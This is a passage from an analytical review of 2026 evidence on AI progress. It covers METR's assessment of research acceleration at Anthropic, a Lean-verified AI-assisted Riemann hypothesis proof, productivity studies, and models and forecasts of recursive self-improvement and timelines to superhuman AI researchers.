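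Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test means noticing what existing tests miss and guessing how a future system might get around the new one, and no program can mark the answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

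These two kinds of task show that a model can complete a week-long programming task and fail at a shorter one that has no clear right answer, but they are too few to establish how far behind AI is at judgement in general. The difference matters especially for forecasts that depend on AI taking over AI research, because researchers have to choose which questions to pursue as well as write code. Tasks from actual research also seem to be harder for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

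### Mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Computers can check even very difficult answers in mathematics, and AI produced remarkable results in the field in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alexandr Wang cited as a sign that superintelligence was arriving.

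The proof has now passed extensive checks, though some reports called it unverified. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo independently repeated the checks and found no errors.

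Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. A proof could also pass by assuming what it is supposed to show. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a reviewer named Sutherland tested for both problems. He confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's definition and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard assumptions. He also compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through other checking programs.

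Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. It runs to about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge admits he has not mastered all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. An error is unlikely to have escaped so many independent checks, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about when people will be able to explain why the hypothesis is true.

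The proof is strong evidence that AI can surpass the best human work in at least one intellectual field, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. But Claude did not work alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He found a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers, and Claude worked out crucial parts of the rest. He also steered the search for about six weeks, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

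A time horizon can't measure an achievement like this. Nobody knows how long the proof would have taken people, who had been trying since 1859, or how many equally hard problems Claude would fail to solve with the same help. Lean also let Claude and Alpöge check quickly and reliably whether each step was right, which people in most professions can't do. A diplomat drafting a treaty may wait years to learn whether a clause was a mistake, and people may still disagree.

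## What AI does in real work, inside AI companies and outside

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but outsiders can only partly check the evidence. In OpenAI's and Google's records of individual tasks, AI does much worse on real research than you would expect from benchmark trends. Outside the AI companies, people produce far more code with AI, but the number of finished programs has grown much less.

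### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest account of AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, test results for released and unreleased models, and data on staffing and computing power. They relied heavily on data that Anthropic supplied, because they did not have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

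Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well pay more for a company whose research has doubled in speed. METR has less reason to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's team also had not expected to find substantial acceleration, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

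METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. By this measure, the company made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

Press accounts give different ranges for the result because METR published several, and they describe different things.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
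|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval allows for chance variation in the scores but assumes that METR analysed them correctly. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the result depends on that assumption. The range in the last row is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it also takes account of evidence that METR could not publish. It is the range to quote for METR's overall conclusion.

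The drop to 1.4 matters because Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can copy ideas that already work, so it can improve faster than the leaders for a while without finding a better way to do research. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. METR accepts that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

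The index also consists of tasks with clear answers, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work. Lewis's objection to capability scales applies here too, because nobody has shown that each point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. METR also lists possible errors in the other direction, since some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing.

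### A jump or a faster climb

The argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace is harder to defend when unreleased models are considered along with released ones. METR had results for three models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

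In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart to see whether a jump combined with a steeper slope would fit. The combination fit quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On METR's trend, the index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. A slope 1.63 times as steep as that earlier one would be about 25. A forecaster who accepts the jump should therefore expect somewhat slower progress than METR's line implies, but not a return to the old rate. Both lines depend on a few models from a few months, so the next two or three releases could change them.

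### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thinks that other causes besides AI played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet do much entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this will soon change.

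The most dramatic figure in METR's report comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where employees used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model sped up their own work. The reported speedup reached about 12 times in October, double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

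Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half in meetings, reading results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, the same work takes her 54% as long as before, so she is less than twice as fast overall. Her colleagues may then have to wait for the same computers or the same manager's approval, in which case the company gains even less.

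METR had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). The problems included the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to give such claims an exact meaning. By his definition, a fourfold acceleration of labour means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but getting four hours of work out of every hour from its technical employees, in meetings and in thinking as well as in coding. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI sped up work that much.

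In his first explanation of METR's findings, Tadepalli used a sevenfold acceleration of labour, which in Greenblatt's model would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later calculated that a company with a gain that large would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up the latest AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either. He also suspects that the format of the question inflates the answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

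OpenAI asked its researchers to weigh AI against other resources. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that these answers imply that people work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

GPT-5.2 was already a useful model, so the answers leave out whatever it contributed. But it is roughly the right baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025, because OpenAI released it that December. The answers are guesses about a choice that nobody at OpenAI has to make, and they are weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose staff may have better models or use them differently. Still, a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than an emoji poll. Tadepalli expects that the true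 effect was larger than the survey implies, though not by much.

Counts of code suggest a bigger gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this increase implies coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. Kwa (2026) uses standard economic models and assumes that code is as good and as concise, line for line, as it used to be. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

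The assumption about conciseness matters a good deal, because if an AI writes three lines where a person would write one, the eightfold increase shrinks to less than threefold before any other correction. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### More computing power for experiments

AI companies use computing power to train the models they release and to run smaller experiments to find out which ideas are worth including in them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but, as Tadepalli points out, it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments.

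Greenblatt thinks such growth in computing power for experiments is very likely. If AI makes each researcher more productive, each has more ideas to test, and a sensible company would give them more computers for testing. He infers this from what Anthropic should have done, not from its accounts. In his model, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

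That alone is not enough to explain METR's result. If the two effects multiply, combining it with the upper figure from the OpenAI survey gives about 1.39 (1.24 × 1.12). That is close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models, but well short of 1.9. Reaching 1.9 would require a further gain of more than a third from another source. Anthropic may have been catching up, or AI may help its researchers more than the survey suggests.

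The two explanations also partly overlap. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that gain too. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because better models can give researchers more help without new hardware, whereas a company that depends on running more experiments has to find more chips, electricity and money.

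The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam, who cites their analysis, notes that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Google DeepMind's recent progress is more evidence against the view that AI assistance drives everything. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tadepalli, like many others, had stopped considering it a serious competitor because he believed the other two companies' better internal models would keep them ahead. DeepMind has since caught up on benchmarks with two new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, although its own figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If a lead in internal AI were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. The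 public models don't settle this, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still have stronger unreleased ones.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

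METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Access to the evidence might not end the argument, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it into an overall view.

Outsiders can test the claim that something changed with Mythos, because they can check the scores of Anthropic's released models. But they can't check the scores of the unreleased models, which are the evidence that a possible jump was the start of a lasting acceleration. They also can't check METR's view of the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, but it says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the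 bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion from the report is relying mainly on this part.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible and would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". About two weeks later, Naam was still complaining that Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

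Anthropic had given a more cautious public account in August. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary, its Risk Report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. METR, which also saw a private version of the report, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

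The two accounts are closer than they appear because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while the Risk Report compares it with what the company could do now without AI. If the pace has doubled, but without AI would be 1.2 times the past pace, then AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. That is below two, although METR's uncertainty extends well above two.

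Anthropic's safety rules depend on how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Such thresholds give outsiders limited protection, because the company itself judges whether it has crossed them and can withhold the evidence.

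Anthropic's other measures of automated research have the same weakness. In the company's tests, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make training code run faster, and the speedup rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to sell shares. The second test also has an unusually clear goal because a computer can time the code, whereas a researcher deciding which model to train has no comparable way to check her choice.

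### What OpenAI and Google recorded

In September OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on its researchers' own tasks, sorted by task length. In November it released a longer series with a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. Naam estimated from these records that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google.

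He compares these lengths with the ones that benchmarks predict. To get the predictions, he converts each company's score on the Epoch index into a time horizon, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five points. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

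Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because the predicted horizons are extrapolated using a rule of thumb. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured on its earlier tasks was four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, not 33 times, so about half of the ratio depends on the extrapolation. Mythos Preview is an older model from another company, though, so its horizon is not the right figure for OpenAI either.

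The two sets of task lengths may also be measured differently, since METR's testers are new to each project. If OpenAI's and Google's lengths reflect the pace of their own specialists, who could be up to 10 times as fast, this alone could reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. Naam knows of this problem and credits the *AI 2027* team with having expected a gap, but he treats a tenfold difference as too small to explain what he found, even though it would explain most of it.

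Tasks that nobody could complete as written can greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its odds of success on those tasks must be eight to one instead of four to one. On the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, this cuts the horizon to less than a third of its length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty does not change his main conclusions. But a small error in the assumed share of bad tasks changes the estimated horizon a lot.

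His claim about growth is harder to dismiss. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. A constant difference in speed between specialists and METR's testers would not explain slower growth, and neither would a constant share of hopeless tasks.

A change in the tasks could still hide progress. Researchers choose what to give an AI, and when a better model arrives they are likely to try it on problems they used to keep for themselves. The success rate for two-hour tasks might then stay the same while the tasks became harder. Four months is also a short period. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled in that time, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI's records missed a single doubling. Another year of monthly figures would be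 much more informative, especially if OpenAI repeated some tasks with each new model.

If progress on real tasks kept pace with the benchmarks, even a 33-fold gap would close after five doublings, or about 18 months, so the growth rate matters more than the present 16 minutes. Naam has good reason not to assume that real tasks will keep pace, but his data do not yet show that they won't.

Naam's findings are also compatible with METR's. An unreliable assistant can still speed up research if a person can quickly recognise a good answer. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If a researcher gave one such task to four agents and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time. The real success rate would be lower, because models fail some tasks on every attempt. But she could still easily save time with a system too unreliable to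 work alone for a day. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of research without people than to METR's estimate that research with people has become faster.

### Programmers and firms elsewhere

In the best-known experiment on programmers outside the AI companies, run by METR from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete their tasks when they used AI tools. That result is now old, and it applies to people who already knew their code very well.

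METR tried to update its developer productivity experiment with a larger group from August 2025, but AI's popularity made the new experiment less reliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained least from it, so the experiment would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied, and could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once.

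A refusal to work without AI shows that developers value it, but not how much more they produce with it, since people may like a tool because it makes the work less tedious. Usage figures have the same limit. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

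Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what a program should do, test it, and persuade people to use it. This is a reason to distrust Anthropic's eightfold increase in code as a measure of research, though more of a research team's extra code may lead to results, because the team can use a rough program once and throw it away.

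AI has affected profits even less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms that have just started using agents would not expect much profit from them yet, and competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers. But if agents could already replace much of the office staff, their effect on costs would be obvious.

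### Whether diffusion sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect this kind of delay to continue for decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, which is much more slowly than laboratories improve it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

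Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and adoption and diffusion as separate stages, each with its own obstacles. Factories gained little from electricity while they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI system for diagnosis has to test it on its own patients, settle who is responsible for mistakes, and change its doctors' daily work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

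On this view, benchmark scores predict social change poorly because they measure only the first stage. The figures from McKinsey and from Demirer and colleagues fit the argument well, but they do not rule out every rival explanation, because a fast-moving technology would also have small effects on profits in its first years.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept nearly all of this and still reply that AI research is an exception. An AI company can use its own model without waiting for customers, regulators or a sales department. Its staff are unusually willing to change how they work, and their product is software they can copy at once. METR's assessment supports this reply, since Anthropic's researchers were already using models that the public had never seen. If AI systems could run the whole research process, a company might develop several generations of them while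 hospitals were still negotiating contracts for the first.

The reply works only if progress in AI research leads to ability in everything else. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that matches or exceeds top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks as one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli notes that people with later forecasts usually dispute this step. They think AI developers will need data from other fields, which research inside an AI company cannot supply.

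Such data often come from using AI in real work. A company can generate millions of programming problems and check the answers overnight, but it can't find out this way how a patient responds to treatment over five years, or which of two negotiating strategies keeps a supplier loyal. If AI has to learn these things from experience, hospitals and businesses will have to adopt it first, and slow adoption would limit AI's abilities as well as its use. If AI can instead learn them from existing records, simulations and general reasoning, the delay may be short.

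## Models and arguments about what remains before human-level AI

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it. Others model how far AI can speed up AI research. One such calculation, from September 2026, suggests that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but one plausible change to the inputs reverses that result. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, largely because of an estimate it derived from METR's report on Anthropic. Several technical arguments against human-level AI arriving soon have fared badly in 2026, though those about reliability, learning on the job and slow data have held up better.

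### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report for Open Philanthropy on when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because nobody knew how to build such a system, she made several estimates of how much computation it took to produce human intelligence in nature, and used them as reference points, which she called biological anchors.

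The simplest anchor is one human upbringing. If a brain performs about 10^15 basic operations a second, 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds, come to 10^24 operations. The largest anchor is the evolution of animal brains, at around 10^41 operations. Others lie in between. They assume an artificial neural network comparable to the brain, and the training it needs depends heavily on how long it must act before it receives feedback on its performance.

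Cotra gave each anchor a weight and compared the combined estimate with trends toward cheaper chips, bigger budgets and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

If training computation and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, they would cover even a range as wide as 10^24 to 10^41 in about 15 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms have cut the amount needed about threefold a year. The combined effect is 12- to 15-fold growth a year. Companies could not keep this up for 15 years, though, because 4.5-fold annual growth would multiply the computation used for training by more than six billion over that time.

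The forecast was also very sensitive to single inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of 16 over a decade, while cutting it to a third every year reduces it by a factor of 59,000. The anchors are doubtful too, because engineers may need far more or far less computation than nature did. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about 20 times the computation of a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 was far from human level.

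Cotra's recent warnings rest on evidence about AI speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that the biological anchors model left out. Mother Jones quotes her as writing in November that this evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This is not her median forecast, because a naive extrapolation ignores obstacles.

### When progress speeds itself up

I. J. Good described that loop in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues dispute that this is unquestionable. Later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones, or may have to wait for things a clever machine can't quickly supply, such as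 chips.

AI progress speeds itself up only if each improvement raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose AI first takes 12 months to double in efficiency. That doubling makes AI a better research assistant but also uses up some of the easy ideas, so the next doubling will take less than 12 months only if the first effect is larger.

| Rise in research output with each doubling | Rise in work needed for the next doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
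|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12, 10, 8.3, 6.9 |
| 25% | 25% | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 25% | 50% | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 |

AI helps to improve AI in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. In that case, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many would fit into six years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system can do that, so some limit would have to end the process, perhaps after two doublings, perhaps after 20.

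*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to express the same condition. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger improvement in the next generation of AI. The number can exceed one before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below one. If coding assistants made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, the pace of research might jump but would not keep rising. Anthropic's doubled pace therefore does not by itself show that Good's loop has begun.

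### Is the condition met?

To find out, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, whose product must exceed one. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set it at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold a year. At that value, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady.

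The second is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. Their figure implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each point adds to research effort. They found almost no direct evidence on this, but they could work out how large it has to be. If 4.5 points must double research effort, each point has to add about 15%.

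They then roughly estimated how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the engineers exaggerated, so the true figure was probably lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect that recent points added more than earlier ones.

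The answer depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite one of tenfold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the condition would be met. On the other hand, if the engineers were only twice as productive, each point would have been worth 4%. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

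The emoji polls at Anthropic do not settle the matter either. A 15% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, would make researchers about nine times as productive, and by October staff were reporting a 12-fold speedup. But by then they had AI models that scored higher than Opus 4.8, so their speedup covers more than 16 points. They were also describing their own tasks, whereas the productivity figure in the model is for all research effort, including experiments.

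The condition may hold only temporarily. Suppose that half the cost of training comes from a process that AI is good at improving and half from one that it isn't. Making the first process 10 times as cheap would make training 1.8 times as efficient. Making it free would only double the efficiency, and any further gains would have to come from the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think it is most likely where a computer can easily check whether a change worked.

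Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. METR's findings at Anthropic show faster progress since October 2025, but they do not refute this prediction, because it is too early to tell whether the rate of progress is continuing to increase.

Money could weaken some of the limits. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors. A little automation elsewhere can therefore matter a great deal, but the simulation starts from fully automated software research,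 and when that will happen is disputed. The extra money also has to be spent on chips and buildings, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's model estimates when AI will reach each of several milestones on the way to superintelligence. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which also needs what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the computing power. The third is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so well beyond most definitions of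 human-level AI.

The team's dates have moved later and then earlier. The team has not always emphasised the same milestone, so the dates in the table are for different ones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 (from the model) |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 (from the model) |
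| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (whole team) |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027*, but had moved to 2028 by the time they published it. Other members expected the explosion later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning one that moves faster than about 80% of the outcomes the forecasters thought possible.

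The December 2025 dates come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site. The AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected less help from AI before that point (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) presented 2034 as Kokotajlo's new forecast for superintelligence, but his personal forecasts were earlier than the model's dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues give his median at the time for the Automated Coder as late 2029.

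### What the earlier versions got wrong

The original model relied heavily on METR's time horizons and allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before. A forecast built that way depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI can do today. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day.

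A critic who went through the model part by part also found that a graph the team had posted on social media did not closely represent the model's typical results, and that two of the model's methods for predicting progress were inconsistent with each other. The team accepted these points, dropped one of its arguments for accelerating growth and offered the critic a $500 reward. The corrections showed that the forecast was less solid than its detail suggested, but not that it was too early.

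The team later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving about 65% as fast as predicted. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. But the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level and has since overtaken the prediction.

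The order reversed in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's boost to research at Anthropic is now five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had done worst on this measure, which within a year became the main reason to believe it, but the change is based on one investigation at one company.

### Which inputs carry the forecast

Until this autumn, the time-horizon inputs were crucial. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. If horizons kept doubling at a constant rate from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2031 under the old inputs and in May 2029 under the new ones. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, earlier than either date, because his model does not assume a constant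 rate.

The November forecast depends mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that assessment to estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, then tried several ways of turning that figure and other evidence into a date.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
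| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising value of each index point to research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of an intelligence explosion by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

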